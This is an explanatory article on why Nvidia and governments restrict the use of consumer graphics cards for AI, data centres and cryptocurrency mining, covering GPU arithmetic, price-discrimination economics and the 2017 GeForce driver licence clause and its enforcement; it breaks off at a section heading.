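# Restrictions on using consumer graphics cards for AI, data centres and cryptocurrency mining

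## Gaming cards and the buyers who compete for them

In September 2026, hardware news sites reported that companies were buying Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, in bulk to build AI servers. A graphics card draws the picture on a computer's screen. Its main chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU), does many simple calculations at once, so it can also mine cryptocurrency or run an AI model. Gamers, miners and AI companies therefore compete for consumer cards, the graphics cards that makers sell to the public mainly for games. Nvidia has tried several times to keep some of these buyers away from consumer cards or steer them towards more expensive products, and the US government restricts which cards can be exported to China.

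The September story rested on photographs of pallets of new retail cards from MSI and Gigabyte. GamesRadar+, in *The GeForce RTX 5090 isn't a "gaming GPU"* (2026), treated the photographs as real, but three days later Amir (2026), in *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000*, warned that they may be AI-generated. There was already other evidence of the practice. Tom's Hardware, in *Seven RTX 5090 GPUs power AI server worth over $30,000*, had described a machine that a Vietnamese shop built for a customer, and Digital Trends had covered a $52,000 server from Comino with eight of the cards. Nobody seems to have counted how many cards are used this way.

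### The arithmetic that games, AI and mining share

A game world consists of triangles, and the computer stores each corner of a triangle as a short list of coordinates. When the player turns, every corner has to move to a new place on the screen. The GPU works out the new place by multiplying the coordinates by a matrix, a grid of numbers that describes the turn. With a 4 × 4 matrix, the new horizontal position is

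$$x' = m_{11}x + m_{12}y + m_{13}z + m_{14}w$$

and three more lines of the same shape give the other coordinates (the fourth, $w$, is a bookkeeping number that lets one matrix handle shifts and perspective as well as turns). That makes 16 multiplications per corner. A scene with a million corners, at 60 frames a second, needs nearly a billion multiplications a second before the GPU has coloured a single pixel. None of them is hard, and no corner has to wait for the result of another. A computer's main processor has a few fast cores that suit long chains of dependent steps. A GPU has thousands of slower ones, and they suit this.

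A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, needs the same operation at a larger size. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, multiplies every one by a learned weight, and adds up the products to make each number in the next list. If a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that is about 16.8 million multiplications to process one word, or piece of a word, in one layer. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the general operation as

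$$C = \alpha AB + \beta C$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are matrices and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are single numbers. If $A$ has $m$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $k$ rows and $n$ columns, the product takes $m \times n \times k$ multiplications, and the GPU can compute each of the $m \times n$ results separately. The layers that programmers use for images, called convolutional layers, come down to the same thing: the blog post *mulling over matrix multiplications in cuda* (2025) describes them as many smaller matrix multiplications.

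Colfax Research's *CUTLASS Tutorial* attributes most of the computing in neural networks, and in many graphics applications, to this operation. That probably slightly overstates its share in games, where a GPU also spends much of its time looking up textures and calculating light and shadow. But graphics and neural networks overlap enough that a chip good at one will be at least decent at the other.

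Nvidia's recent GPUs contain tensor cores, which Modular's *Tensor Cores* defines as specialised units for multiplying matrices and adding up the results. One instruction to a tensor core updates a small block of the answer, whereas an ordinary core would need a long sequence of single multiplications and additions. Nvidia first built tensor cores into a data-centre product and then, from 2018, into gaming cards too. Games use them for DLSS (Deep Learning Super Sampling). The card saves time by drawing each frame at a low resolution, and a neural network estimates how the frame would have looked at a high one. Later versions also generate entire extra frames. Because games now use AI, Nvidia can't restrict AI work on gaming cards by simply removing the AI hardware.

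Unlike AI, cryptocurrency mining doesn't use matrix multiplication. A miner takes a batch of transactions, adds a guessed number, and runs them through a hash function, a formula that scrambles its input into what looks like a random number. If the result falls below a target, the miner wins new coins; if it doesn't, the miner guesses again. Miners can't work backwards from the target, so they can only win more coins by making more guesses per second, which they call the hash rate. As with graphics calculations, the guesses don't depend on one another. Ethereum, the cryptocurrency that drove most mining on graphics cards until it abandoned mining in 2022, also made each guess read from a table several gigabytes in size. This favoured fast memory, which gaming cards have because games need it for textures.

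### The product ladder

GPU makers sell three tiers of product. The lowest tier is consumer cards, which are Nvidia's GeForce line and the Radeon line from its main rival, AMD. Professional cards, for workstations and servers, use similar chips but have more memory and cost much more. The top tier is data-centre accelerators, which are server GPUs with very fast memory and fast links to other GPUs. The largest customers now order accelerators by the rack. Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, links 72 GPUs so that they work almost as one machine.

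Nvidia's professional and data-centre cards have long cost far more than its gaming cards. Morris (2018) reported in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers* that in January 2018 a high-end GeForce card cost more than $700 and a Tesla V100 accelerator nearly $10,000. In September 2026 GamesRadar+ put the price of Nvidia's top professional card, which has 96GB of memory, at $16,000. The RTX 5090, which has 32GB, had launched at $1,999 and by then cost more than $5,000.

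AI buyers compare these cards largely on memory. To run quickly, a model has to fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140GB, which fits on two of the professional cards or five RTX 5090s. The seven-card machine from Vietnam had 224GB in all. Spreading a model over more cards adds delays, because the cards must keep passing results to each other and consumer cards have no fast link between them, but a buyer on a budget may well accept a slower machine.

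Graphics cards in different product tiers often share a chip. Nvidia uses the GB202 design in the RTX 5090 and in professional and data-centre cards, so it can put each finished chip in whichever product pays best. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production*, relayed a leak that Nvidia had diverted GB202 chips to more profitable products and stopped supplying them for GeForce cards altogether. Nvidia had not announced this, and the source was a notice from an unnamed factory, so the claim may be wrong. Nvidia can't divert gaming chips to its biggest accelerators, because those use their own chip designs.

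### What each party wants

Gamers want cards to be in stock at close to their launch price. Their complaint in 2026 is much the same as in 2021, when miners were buying up the stock. GamesRadar+ argued that the situation is now worse, because gamers have no chance of beating companies to the cards and nothing discourages those companies from buying. But some gamers mined on their own cards overnight and used the coins to pay for the hardware, and others run AI models at home, so a restriction meant to protect gamers also limits how some of them can use their cards.

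Miners want the most guesses per dollar of hardware and electricity, but they also care about resale. If the price of the coin collapses, they can still sell a gaming card, while a machine that can only mine may have no buyer. This gives them a reason to prefer consumer cards even when a maker offers them an alternative.

Small AI firms, universities and hobbyists are drawn to gaming cards by their price. An RTX 5090 costs far less than the equivalent accelerator, and TechRadar's *Barebone air-cooled AI server with 7 RTX 5090 GPUs goes on sale* notes that several together can support very large language models. When Nvidia changed its licence terms at the end of 2017, The Register suggested that academic research could suffer most. According to Morris, an Nvidia spokesperson replied that most academic projects are too small to count as data centres. Even if that is true, a growing lab still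 depends on how Nvidia interprets its own definition of a data centre.

Large cloud companies have little use for gaming cards. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and the specialist AI clouds CoreWeave and Nebius as already running Vera Rubin racks. If anything, these companies gain from restrictions, which stop small competitors from filling a building with cheap GeForce cards and undercutting their rental prices.

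Nvidia now earns most of its revenue from data centres. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it reported $107.6 billion from data centres out of $115.8 billion in total. Gaming brought in $16.0 billion of $215.9 billion, or about 7%, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Data Center Revenue Reached $193.7 Billion in Fiscal 2026* (2026). Gaming's current share is not public because Nvidia has reported it in a single figure with workstations, cars and everything else since April 2026, as Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* explains.

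Given these figures, Nvidia has a clear motive to stop AI firms from buying cheap cards instead of expensive ones. The motive is weaker when a firm could never have afforded the expensive card, because the GeForce sale is then extra revenue. Nvidia also has reasons to look after gamers beyond what its quarterly reports show. Gamers kept buying through every earlier slump in mining, and many programmers first learn Nvidia's tools on a GeForce card at home.

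The conflict was clearest with miners. They paid well, but their demand could disappear within a month, and they would then sell their used cards in competition with new ones. In the meantime, gamers who couldn't find a GeForce card had a reason to try AMD or a games console. Nvidia has at different times accommodated miners and restricted them. Its licence change barred GeForce cards from data centres but made an exception for mining. Morris guessed that Nvidia saw a bubble and was happy to take the short-term sales. Less than four years later, Nvidia was selling gaming cards that it had deliberately made slower at mining.

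AMD also sells accelerators, under the name Instinct, but it has a smaller share of that market than Nvidia. It therefore loses less when someone uses a cheap gaming card in place of an accelerator, and it can win customers by not restricting its gaming cards. These incentives suggest that AMD would restrict them less than Nvidia does, whatever its views on gamers.

Between the chip designers and the public stand firms such as MSI and Gigabyte, which buy GPUs from Nvidia or AMD and build the finished cards, and then the shops. They get paid whoever the buyer is, and scarcity suits some of them: Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia RTX 5090 ships in bizarre 8-motherboard bundle*, compared one seller's habit of tying the card to unwanted parts with the crypto boom. But card builders depend on Nvidia for chips and can't afford trouble with the US government. When a photograph of pallets of MSI's RTX 5090s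 turned up in China, where US rules bar the card, MSI quickly denied having sent them. It said that it ships only two variants there, the RTX 5090 D and D V2, as Overclock3D's *MSI denies involvement in HUGE Chinese RTX 5090 imports* reports, and it blamed unauthorised distributors. (These pallets are a separate matter from the doubtful September pictures; heise online, in *MSI*, noted that the company did not dispute that the image was genuine.)

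Governments take an interest in graphics cards for reasons unrelated to gamers. The United States wants to slow China's progress in AI and treats powerful GPUs, including a few that people buy for games, as a strategic good. It also wants American chip companies to prosper, and the two aims conflict over sales to China. In its forecast for the quarter after October 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing there, according to the company's statement in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

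### Two questions and four levers

Arguments about these restrictions tend to confuse whether anyone can control how a general-purpose processor is used after it is sold with whether anyone should. The first question is a matter of engineering and law. The second depends on who gains and loses, and on what buyers are entitled to do with their cards. Answering one doesn't settle the other. Users completely bypassed Nvidia's mining limiter after about a year, according to 3DM's *AI企业被曝批量采购RTX 5090组建服务器 部分零售报价突破5000美元* (2026), but that doesn't show that gamers had a weak claim to the cards. An unbreakable limiter could still be a bad idea if it priced universities out of research. Enforceability does affect whether a restriction is justified, because one that only scrupulous buyers obey burdens them and leaves everyone else alone, which is hard to defend however good the aim.

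Makers and governments have used four levers so far:

- A licence. Nvidia owns the driver, the software that an operating system needs in order to use the card, and its licence for GeForce drivers forbids most use in data centres.
- Missing features. The maker leaves out, or switches off, things that AI firms and scientists want and most games can do without, such as very large memory and fast links between cards.
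- A workload limiter. The card detects one particular job and slows it down, as Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate (LHR) did from 2021, when it roughly halved the speed of Ethereum mining on most cards in the RTX 30 series.
- An export rule. A government forbids companies to ship cards above a set level of performance to certain countries without its permission, even when the buyer only wants to play games.

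## Why a seller makes restricted versions

A seller that restricts a graphics card has to pay lawyers to write a licence or engineers to build a workload limiter, and it loses buyers if it removes a feature they wanted. It presumably expects to earn more overall from the restriction. The standard explanation is price discrimination, which means charging buyers different prices according to what they will pay, not what the product costs. A data centre that expects to earn thousands of dollars from a card will pay far more for it than someone who wants to play games, and the seller would like to charge each of them what they will pay.

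### Two prices and the problem of resale

A cinema that gives students a discount bases its price on who the buyer is, which the economist McAfee (2006) calls direct price discrimination in *£ecture$ on Pri¢ing*. In indirect price discrimination, the seller makes the same offers to everybody, and buyers sort themselves by which offer they choose. GPU makers depend mostly on the indirect kind because a shop can't easily tell whether a graphics card will end up in a bedroom or a server. Both kinds require some power over prices, since a firm without market power has to sell everything at cost (Ellison, *Price Discrimination*, MIT lecture slides).

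Resale is the main obstacle to charging gamers and data centres different prices for the same card. If Nvidia sold a card at $800 to gamers and $5,000 to data centres, someone would soon buy fifty at the lower price and offer them to data centres for $2,000 each. Ellison shows that a seller gains nothing by charging different prices when each buyer wants a single unit and resale is easy.

McAfee lists eight ways in which sellers prevent resale. Some are no use for graphics cards. Transport costs, for example, discourage the resale of gravel, but a card fits in a suitcase. A contract is possible but may be expensive to enforce. McAfee used to get free textbooks on condition that he didn't sell them, but he sold some anyway, and some companies shave the words "professor's desk copy" off such books. The seller can also change the product. When Brazil switched its cars to ethanol in the 1970s,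 it added a little petrol to stop people drinking the fuel, which did no harm to engines. A GPU maker that wants to sell cheaply to gamers needs a similar change that gamers hardly notice but that makes the card unacceptable to data centres.

### Worse on purpose

In *Versioning Information Goods*, Varian (1997) uses the term "versioning" for selling a good version at a high price and a worse one at a low price. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in notes to their book *Information Rules*, give the example of a publisher whose information loses value if it arrives late. Forty impatient customers would each pay $100 for the information immediately or $40 for it late. Sixty patient customers would each pay $50 or $30. If the publisher sells only the immediate version, its best price is $50, which brings in $5,000 from all 100 customers.

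Now suppose the seller adds a late version at $30. It can't charge $100 for the immediate version, because an impatient customer could buy the late one instead and be $10 better off. The immediate version has to leave these customers at least $10 better off too, so the seller can charge at most $90 for it. Revenue rises to $5,400, which is 40 × $90 plus 60 × $30.

The publisher could win back some of that $10 by making the late version even less attractive to impatient customers. Varian shows that this holds generally. A seller who slightly lowers the quality of the cheap version loses a little revenue from the people who buy it, but can charge more for the good version. The seller keeps lowering the quality until the next cut would lose as much as it gained. Varian quotes the nineteenth-century French economist Dupuit on railways that ran third-class carriages without roofs, even though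 a roof would have cost very little. Dupuit wrote that the company treated the poor this way "not because it wants to hurt them, but to frighten the rich", meaning the passengers who could afford second class.

One of Varian's software examples looks a lot like a ban on data-centre use. Microsoft sold Windows NT Workstation 4.0 for about $260 and limited it to ten simultaneous connections, which was too few for a busy web server. The Server edition accepted hundreds and cost at least $730, although an analysis by O'Reilly Software found that the two systems were essentially the same.

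*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) studies sellers that deliberately make some units of a finished product worse, even when this saves no money. One of its examples is IBM's LaserPrinter E, launched in 1990. It cost $1,500, according to Tech Monitor, and printed five pages a minute, while the standard LaserPrinter printed ten. University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) recounts that PC Magazine found the two machines to be identical, except that the cheaper one had a few extra chips. These chips made the printer pause between instructions, and they probably made it slightly more expensive to build than the fast model. However, Tech Monitor had reported at the launch that the E used a slower printing engine from another company, Okidata, although it also reported that owners could convert the printer to ten pages a minute. Intel similarly sold the 486SX, a 486DX processor with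 the maths coprocessor switched off.

Deneckere and McAfee showed that selling a damaged good can be a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, even though it can look like a swindle. According to Varian, this happens easily when there are two distinct groups of buyers and the seller would otherwise serve only the group that pays more. It is still possible with many kinds of buyer, but the conditions are much stricter.

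### When the restriction brings in new buyers

Suppose that a graphics card costs $400 to make and that the maker can build as many as it likes. It can also build a restricted version at the same cost. There are 100 gamers and 20 data-centre buyers, and each wants one card. They would pay at most:

| Buyer | Full card | Restricted card |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 100 gamers | $800 | $800 |
| Each of 20 data-centre buyers | $5,000 | $1,000 |

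If the maker sells only the full card, it has two sensible prices. At $800, everyone buys and the profit is 120 × $400, or $48,000. At $5,000, only the data centres buy and the profit is 20 × $4,600, or $92,000. So the maker charges $5,000, and gamers don't buy the card.

Next the maker offers both versions and charges $800 for the restricted one. A data-centre buyer who took the restricted card would come out $200 ahead, so the full card has to offer at least as good a deal. Its price can't be higher than $4,800. (At exactly $4,800 the buyer is indifferent; assume that the full card wins.) The profit in dollars is

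$$100 \times (800 - 400) + 20 \times (4{,}800 - 400) = 128{,}000$$

The maker earns $36,000 more than before and each data-centre buyer saves $200. Gamers pay the full $800 that a card is worth to them, so on paper they only break even, but they now have cards. This is the best case for restrictions. Without a restriction, the maker couldn't offer gamers an $800 card and still charge data centres $4,800, because the data centres would buy the $800 card.

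But the maker has to choose the restriction carefully. Suppose it halved the card's speed, and this halved the card's value to everyone. Gamers would then pay $400, which only covers the cost. A data-centre buyer would value the slow card at $2,500 and could get it for $400, a gain of $2,100, so the maker would have to cut the price of the full card to $2,900. Its profit would be $50,000, much less than if it sold only to data centres at $5,000 a card.

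McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, works out the general rule. Let $v$ be the most that a buyer would pay for the full version, $\lambda(v)$ the most that the same buyer would pay for the restricted version, and $c$ the cost of making either one. The rule depends on the fraction

$$\frac{\lambda(v) - c}{v - c}$$

which is the share of the possible gain from a sale that survives the restriction. If the fraction rises with $v$, the seller should offer only one version. If it falls as $v$ rises, at least around the price that the seller would charge for a single version, two versions earn more. A restriction that takes the same percentage off everyone's value therefore never pays.

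For a gamer in the example, the fraction is 400/400, or 1. For a data-centre buyer it is 600/4,600, or about 0.13, so the restriction easily passes. McAfee's proof assumes a smooth range of buyers, and surprisingly, the result doesn't depend on how many buyers there are at each point in the range. With only two groups, the size of each group does matter, but even a restriction that left the card worth $2,700 to a data centre would be slightly more profitable than selling to data centres alone.

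McAfee's ideal restriction leaves the product fully useful to the buyers who pay less and makes it as bad as possible for those who pay more. In the example, the maker would like to reduce the restricted card's value to a data centre from $1,000 to $800. Data centres would then gain nothing by buying the restricted card, so the full card would sell at $5,000. Profit would reach $132,000, the same as if the maker could charge every buyer the most they would pay. This suggests that a GPU maker should restrict things that AI needs and most games don't, such as very large memory, and otherwise keep its gaming cards fast.

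McAfee found that the theory fitted the Home and Professional editions of Windows XP well but was not much help with the versions of Microsoft Office 2003. Also, not every weaker product is a damaged good. McAfee assumes that both versions cost the same to make, because a competitive market would then offer only the better one, and any cheaper, worse version must be price discrimination. A gaming card with less memory costs less to make, so production costs explain some of the price gap between real cards.

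### When everyone would have bought anyway

If there are 300 gamers instead of 100 and everything else stays the same, the maker still earns a profit of $92,000 by selling the full card at $5,000. At $800, it sells 320 cards and earns a profit of $128,000, so it charges $800 and everybody gets a full card.

With two versions, at $800 and $4,800, profit rises to $208,000. The maker sells no extra cards, and the additional $80,000 comes entirely from the 20 data-centre buyers, who each pay $4,000 more for the same card. The maker's profit plus what buyers gain over the price they pay comes to $212,000 with or without the restriction.

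This example also favours the maker, because it assumes gamers lose nothing. If each gamer valued the restricted card at $790 instead of $800, perhaps because they sometimes want to run an AI model at home, the total would fall by $3,000. The maker would still earn $204,800, so it would restrict the card anyway.

According to Varian, versioning probably makes people better off overall if it serves a market that the seller would otherwise ignore, and makes them worse off if it doesn't. Ellison proves a related result, that direct price discrimination can't increase total welfare unless it increases total sales.

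In the example, the outcome switches at 210 gamers, where the maker would earn the same from either single price. With fewer gamers, the restriction gives them a card they wouldn't otherwise have had, while with more it only makes data centres pay more. So to judge a real restriction, you need to know what the maker would have charged without it, which nobody can observe. The number of gamers alone isn't enough to guess that price, because it depends on the profit from each group.

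Nvidia today seems closer to the case in which gamers would go without if there were only one price. Gaming brings in so little of its revenue that it would presumably not set that price to suit gamers. The comparison is loose because Nvidia's biggest accelerators don't use gaming chips.

Design costs give the seller another argument for restricted versions. Shapiro and Varian describe a newsletter that 100 readers value at $20 and 1,000 readers at $6 if it comes out on Wednesday. Everyone would pay $5 for a Friday version. The best single price is $6, which brings in $6,600. Selling the Wednesday version at $20 and the Friday version at $5 would bring in $7,000. If the newsletter cost $6,800 to write, the publisher could cover that only by selling both versions. Similarly, if the card with 300 gamers cost $200,000 to design, no single price would cover that, but selling two versions would.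 This argument is more plausible for a small chip company than for one as large as Nvidia.

### When chips are scarce

So far, the maker could build as many cards as it wanted. Suppose instead that it can get only 20 chips. Each chip earns a profit of $4,600 in a full card and $400 in a restricted one, so the maker puts all 20 in full cards. With no cheaper version on sale, it can charge data centres the whole $5,000. It would make no gaming cards even if a million gamers would each pay $800.

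Gamers get at most the chips left over after data-centre buyers are supplied. If the maker has 120 chips and there are 20 data-centre buyers, it can build up to 100 gaming cards. With 60 such buyers it can build no more than 60, and with 120 it has no reason to build any. The restriction is equally strong in all three cases. To compete for a scarce chip, a gaming card would have to earn $4,600, as a data-centre card does, so it would have to sell for $5,000.

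A restriction can still influence who gets the gaming cards that reach the shops. Suppose that 20 restricted cards go on sale at $800 when data centres can't find any full ones. A data-centre buyer would pay up to $1,000 for a restricted card and would outbid gamers, if necessary by paying a reseller. If a tighter restriction cut the card's value in a data centre to $600, gamers would get the cards instead. But it would give the maker no more reason to put chips in gaming cards, since each chip would still earn $400 there. To reserve scarce chips for gamers, the maker would have to give up $4,200 of profit on each.

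Would a planner who cared about welfare instead of profit restrict the cards? Tokarski (2025), in *Screening with Tolls and Damages*, studies how such a planner should share out a fixed supply. The planner can use tolls, such as prices and queues, or damages, which make the good itself less valuable. Tokarski counts restrictions on use as damages. Someone who values the intact good at $v$, receives it at quality $x$ (between 0 and 1) and bears a toll $t$ ends up with

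$$xv - t$$

Tokarski proves that when there is one kind of scarce good, any scheme with damages has a Pareto improvement that uses only tolls.

Suppose the planner wants to keep out everyone who values a card at less than $800. It could charge $800 for an intact card, or halve the card's quality and charge $400. Both schemes exclude the same people. But a buyer who values an intact card at $1,000 gains $200 under the first scheme and only $100 under the second, because halving the quality takes the most value from the people who value the card most.

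This doesn't fully settle the question for graphics cards. The damage in Tokarski's model lowers everyone's value for a good by the same percentage, whereas a well-chosen restriction barely affects gamers. Tokarski also finds that damages can be useful when there are two kinds of good and people who value one highly tend to value the other highly too. Graphics cards may fit that description, since a data centre will often pay more than a gamer for almost any card. The model also measures welfare by what people would pay, so it leaves out the view that gamers should get some of the cards even though companies would pay more. A planner who held that view might prefer a queue to a high price, thinking that gamers have more time than money, but companies can pay people to queue.

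### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example has only one maker, but competition would limit what a maker can earn from a restriction. Suppose a rival sells an unrestricted card for $1,500, and a data centre values it at $4,000 because its software is less convenient. The data centre would gain $2,500 by buying the rival's card, so the first maker can't charge more than $2,500 for its full card, however tightly it restricts the cheap one.

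In the example, buyers also never resell their cards. A maker that expects to compete with its own used cards may want restrictions for reasons unrelated to today's prices. Miners won't buy a card that is useless for mining, so they won't be reselling it when mining collapses.

Universities and small firms fall between the two groups and can lose badly when the maker sells two versions. If the example with 300 gamers also includes ten research labs, each lab might value the full card at $2,000 and the restricted one at $700. When the maker sells only the full card, at $800, each lab buys one. When it sells a restricted card at $800 and a full one at $4,800, the labs buy neither. The maker still prefers to sell two versions, but $16,000 of value is lost, not counting whatever the labs would have discovered. Some of those discoveries might have created new demand for GPUs, in which case the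 maker loses too.

A maker with only 20 chips might still put a few in gaming cards, so that gamers don't switch to a rival and will still be customers when AI demand drops. Whether that is worth $4,200 a chip depends on how long the shortage lasts and how easily gamers forgive, which the example leaves out because it covers only one round of sales.

Building the restriction and stopping people from getting around it also costs money. The maker would pay up to $36,000 for it with 100 gamers and up to $80,000 with 300, although in the larger market the restriction creates nothing of value, so the whole cost is wasted. Buyers may still get around it. McAfee describes a Sharp DVD player that could play European discs but came with a remote control whose plastic cover hid the necessary button, so owners cut a hole in the cover.

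If buyers can bypass the restriction, the maker can end up worse off than if it had never sold a restricted card. In the earlier example of 100 gamers and 20 data-centre buyers, each data-centre buyer who learns to unlock the $800 card costs the maker $4,000. If nine do, profit falls from $128,000 to $92,000, which is what the maker could have earned by selling only to data centres. If ten or more do, the maker would have earned more without a gaming card.

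## The driver licence that bars data-centre use

Near the end of 2017, Nvidia added a clause to the driver licence for its GeForce cards and for Titan, a more expensive line that researchers often bought. Under this clause, the licence doesn't cover using the software in data centres, except for blockchain work, which includes cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia could impose this restriction without making a new chip or a second version of any card. The clause also applied to cards that customers already owned, once they installed a newer driver.

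The best available date for the licence change is 30 November 2017, although it rests on Sakura Internet alone. Sakura, a large Japanese hosting company, gave that date in a notice to its customers on 21 December, according to a machine translation that TechPowerUp published. Lambda Labs' *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, from a company that sells GPU computers, takes the date from the same notice. The Register, in *Nvidia*, reported in early January 2018 that Nvidia had changed the licence within the past few days. It relied on a copy in Google's cache, dated 31 December 2017, that didn't have the clause. But Sakura's notice was earlier, and a user quoted the clause from Nvidia's website on 30 December in the forum thread *No Geforce in datacenter* (boboviz, 2017), so Google had probably stored an old copy or another country's version of the page.

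### Data centres but not miners

Nvidia said it had never designed GeForce and Titan cards to run around the clock in stacked racks, and that it wanted to discourage their misuse in "demanding, large-scale enterprise environments". Its data-centre line at the time, Tesla, came with a three-year warranty for such work, technical support and a guaranteed supply. Nvidia's argument has some merit, because many gaming cards blow hot air into the computer's case, which is a problem when several sit side by side.

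But if Nvidia was worried about heavy use, it could have refused to honour the warranty. A technician at an academic medical research facility told The Register that most places would accept losing the warranty on a consumer card in a server, but that the clause exposed researchers to legal threats. One contributor to the boboviz thread also pointed out that, if heavy use was the worry, it was strange to permit mining, which works a card hard all day.

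Critics, including HotHardware in *NVIDIA EULA Update Forbids GeForce GPUs In Data Centers*, thought that Nvidia was protecting its profit on Tesla cards such as the V100, which cost more than ten times as much as a fast GeForce card. bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* (2018) explains why the company acted when it did. For years Nvidia had deliberately slowed GeForce cards at double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need but games don't. The Register gave the double-precision speed of the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti as 0.355 TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) and the V100's as about 7, roughly 20 times as fast. Neural networks run well on less precise numbers, so AI buyers didn't care about the gap, and Nvidia couldn't slow the less precise arithmetic without slowing games. A licence term could still separate AI buyers from gamers,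 letting Nvidia charge them different prices at little cost to itself.

This reading also explains the exception better than Nvidia did. Besides Morris's guess about a bubble, there is Pirzada's suggestion, in *NVIDIA Prohibits Use Of GeForce GPUs In Datacenters, Only Blockchain Processing Allowed*, that Nvidia had spent nothing on research for mining, so any card it sold to miners was extra income. A miner who couldn't use GeForce cards would more likely have bought a Radeon card from AMD than a Tesla. Pirzada thought Radeon cards were better for mining than most of Nvidia's range. AI firms had less choice because most had built their programs on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs, and Data Center Dynamics noted that AMD's competing software had been less successful. If Nvidia had barred miners too, it would probably have lost GeForce sales and gained few Tesla sales.

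### How the licence reaches the card

Nvidia sells its GeForce cards, but under the original licence it gives people permission to use the driver only on certain terms. The licence doesn't cover the sale of the cards. Installing the driver makes a copy of it, and copyright lets Nvidia decide who may make copies. A data centre can therefore own GeForce cards outright and still have no permission to install the driver it needs to use them.

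Under Nvidia's current agreement, dated 25 February 2025, a breach ends the licence automatically and without notice. The user must then stop using the driver and destroy every copy. The driver keeps working until somebody removes it, so Nvidia has to discover the breach and complain to enforce these terms.

Lambda Labs concluded that drivers released before 30 November 2017 were still safe to use in a data centre. Nvidia's next gaming cards, in 2018, needed newer drivers, so this option was limited to older cards. Owners of those cards also eventually need updates to fix security holes, and a commenter in Slashdot's *Nvidia Wants To Prohibit Consumer GPU Use In Datacenters* objected that Nvidia could use this to change the terms on hardware people had already bought.

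Licence terms also varied between downloads. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, packaged a driver from Nvidia's 470 series, which dates from 2021, with an older licence that forbids renting out the software but has no data-centre clause. The package comes from a branch that Nvidia maintains for data-centre cards, so it is weak evidence about GeForce. Still, in a dispute, a host's lawyer would want to check which licence the host had accepted.

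Open-source drivers are another way to avoid the restriction, but a limited one. Debian notes in its package of the later 550 series that source files for the part of the driver that runs inside the Linux kernel carry the MIT licence, which permits any use. The part that runs CUDA is still proprietary. Independent engineers have written another open-source driver, Nouveau, largely by working out how Nvidia's driver behaves. A host that used only Nouveau wouldn't need Nvidia's driver licence, but it couldn't run CUDA, which most AI software for Nvidia cards depends on.

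### What counts as a data centre

Nvidia did not define "datacenter" in the licence. When The Register asked for a definition, a spokesperson acknowledged that there are many types, but said they are typically larger deployments, often in racks of several servers, that give many users access to always-on GPUs. Lambda Labs guessed that a warehouse full of servers would count and a small rack in an office would not. A university cluster with 40 cards in a basement falls between those two examples, but it fits most of the spokesperson's description.

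Small rendering firms had the same trouble. They link several computers full of GeForce cards to draw frames for films and adverts. In the forum thread started by Phantom107 (2017), *New NVIDIA EULA prohibits GTX/Titan cards in datacenters*, a firm that was building an automated rendering service for its website asked whether this made it a data centre. An employee of the company behind the rendering software said no, and cited a definition from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The firm was relieved, but the definition probably did cover it, since it includes any complex of servers and networks that provides "application, compute, and/or storage services", and a rendering website provides an application. Nvidia had also not adopted that definition.

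Nvidia said publicly that it had no intention of prohibiting non-commercial uses, or other research that doesn't operate "at data center scale". But it never wrote this into the licence, as the contributor to the boboviz thread who questioned the mining exception also pointed out. The current agreement replaces all other communications on the subject, and only a signed document can change it. An American court might still refuse to let Nvidia sue a university that had relied on the public statement, under the doctrine of estoppel, but a cautious university lawyer wouldn't want to depend on that.

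### Enforcement

Only one confrontation seems to have become public. Nvidia wrote to Sakura Internet about its Quad GPU servers, which contained Titan X cards. Judging by a machine translation, Nvidia argued that, under the new terms, downloading the GeForce driver to these servers infringed its right to control reproduction under copyright. It asked Sakura to stop providing the servers to customers who had downloaded the driver on or after 7 December 2017.

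Sakura said it was discussing the argument with experts. In the meantime it suspended new orders for Titan X servers and kept renting out servers with Tesla cards, so Nvidia got much of what it wanted by sending a letter. Neither company appears to have announced how the dispute ended. Sakura Internet's *高火力シリーズ 仕様一覧* (2025), a price sheet for the same series of servers, lists the Tesla V100, but Sakura would presumably have retired the Titan X by then anyway because of its age.

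Nvidia described a gentler procedure to The Register, saying that when it learns of an unlicensed use, it talks to the user about the reasons and looks for another way to meet their needs. It advised anyone who was unsure to contact its enterprise sales department, which also sells Tesla cards. Any cases settled this way would leave no public trace, so the lack of lawsuits doesn't show that Nvidia never enforces the clause.

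Hosts that breach the licence are the easiest to find because they advertise. A company that uses its GeForce servers only internally is much harder to catch. Users must give Nvidia information that it reasonably requests to check compliance, but Nvidia has to suspect them first. The driver's Windows installer also collects details of the GPU, main processor and operating system, but many AI servers run Linux, and the stated purposes of the collection are to configure the system, deliver content and improve products. Eight identical gaming cards in one machine would look suspicious, but Nvidia couldn't tell from that whether the machine was in a data centre or a garage.

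It is harder to find out what universities and small firms did. Most of the evidence is forum posts by people who were worried. Papenbrock (2018), in *Nvidia restricts use of GPUs in data centers*, told colleagues on PANDA, a particle physics experiment in Germany, that the clause was one of the strongest arguments against building their software on CUDA. Papenbrock preferred OpenCL, an open alternative that also runs on other makers' chips. A small animation studio in Washington called the clause bad news, because it had started moving its work to GPUs in the expectation that they would become cheap to rent in the cloud. Nobody seems to have counted how many labs or firms changed what they bought.

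### The clause in 2026

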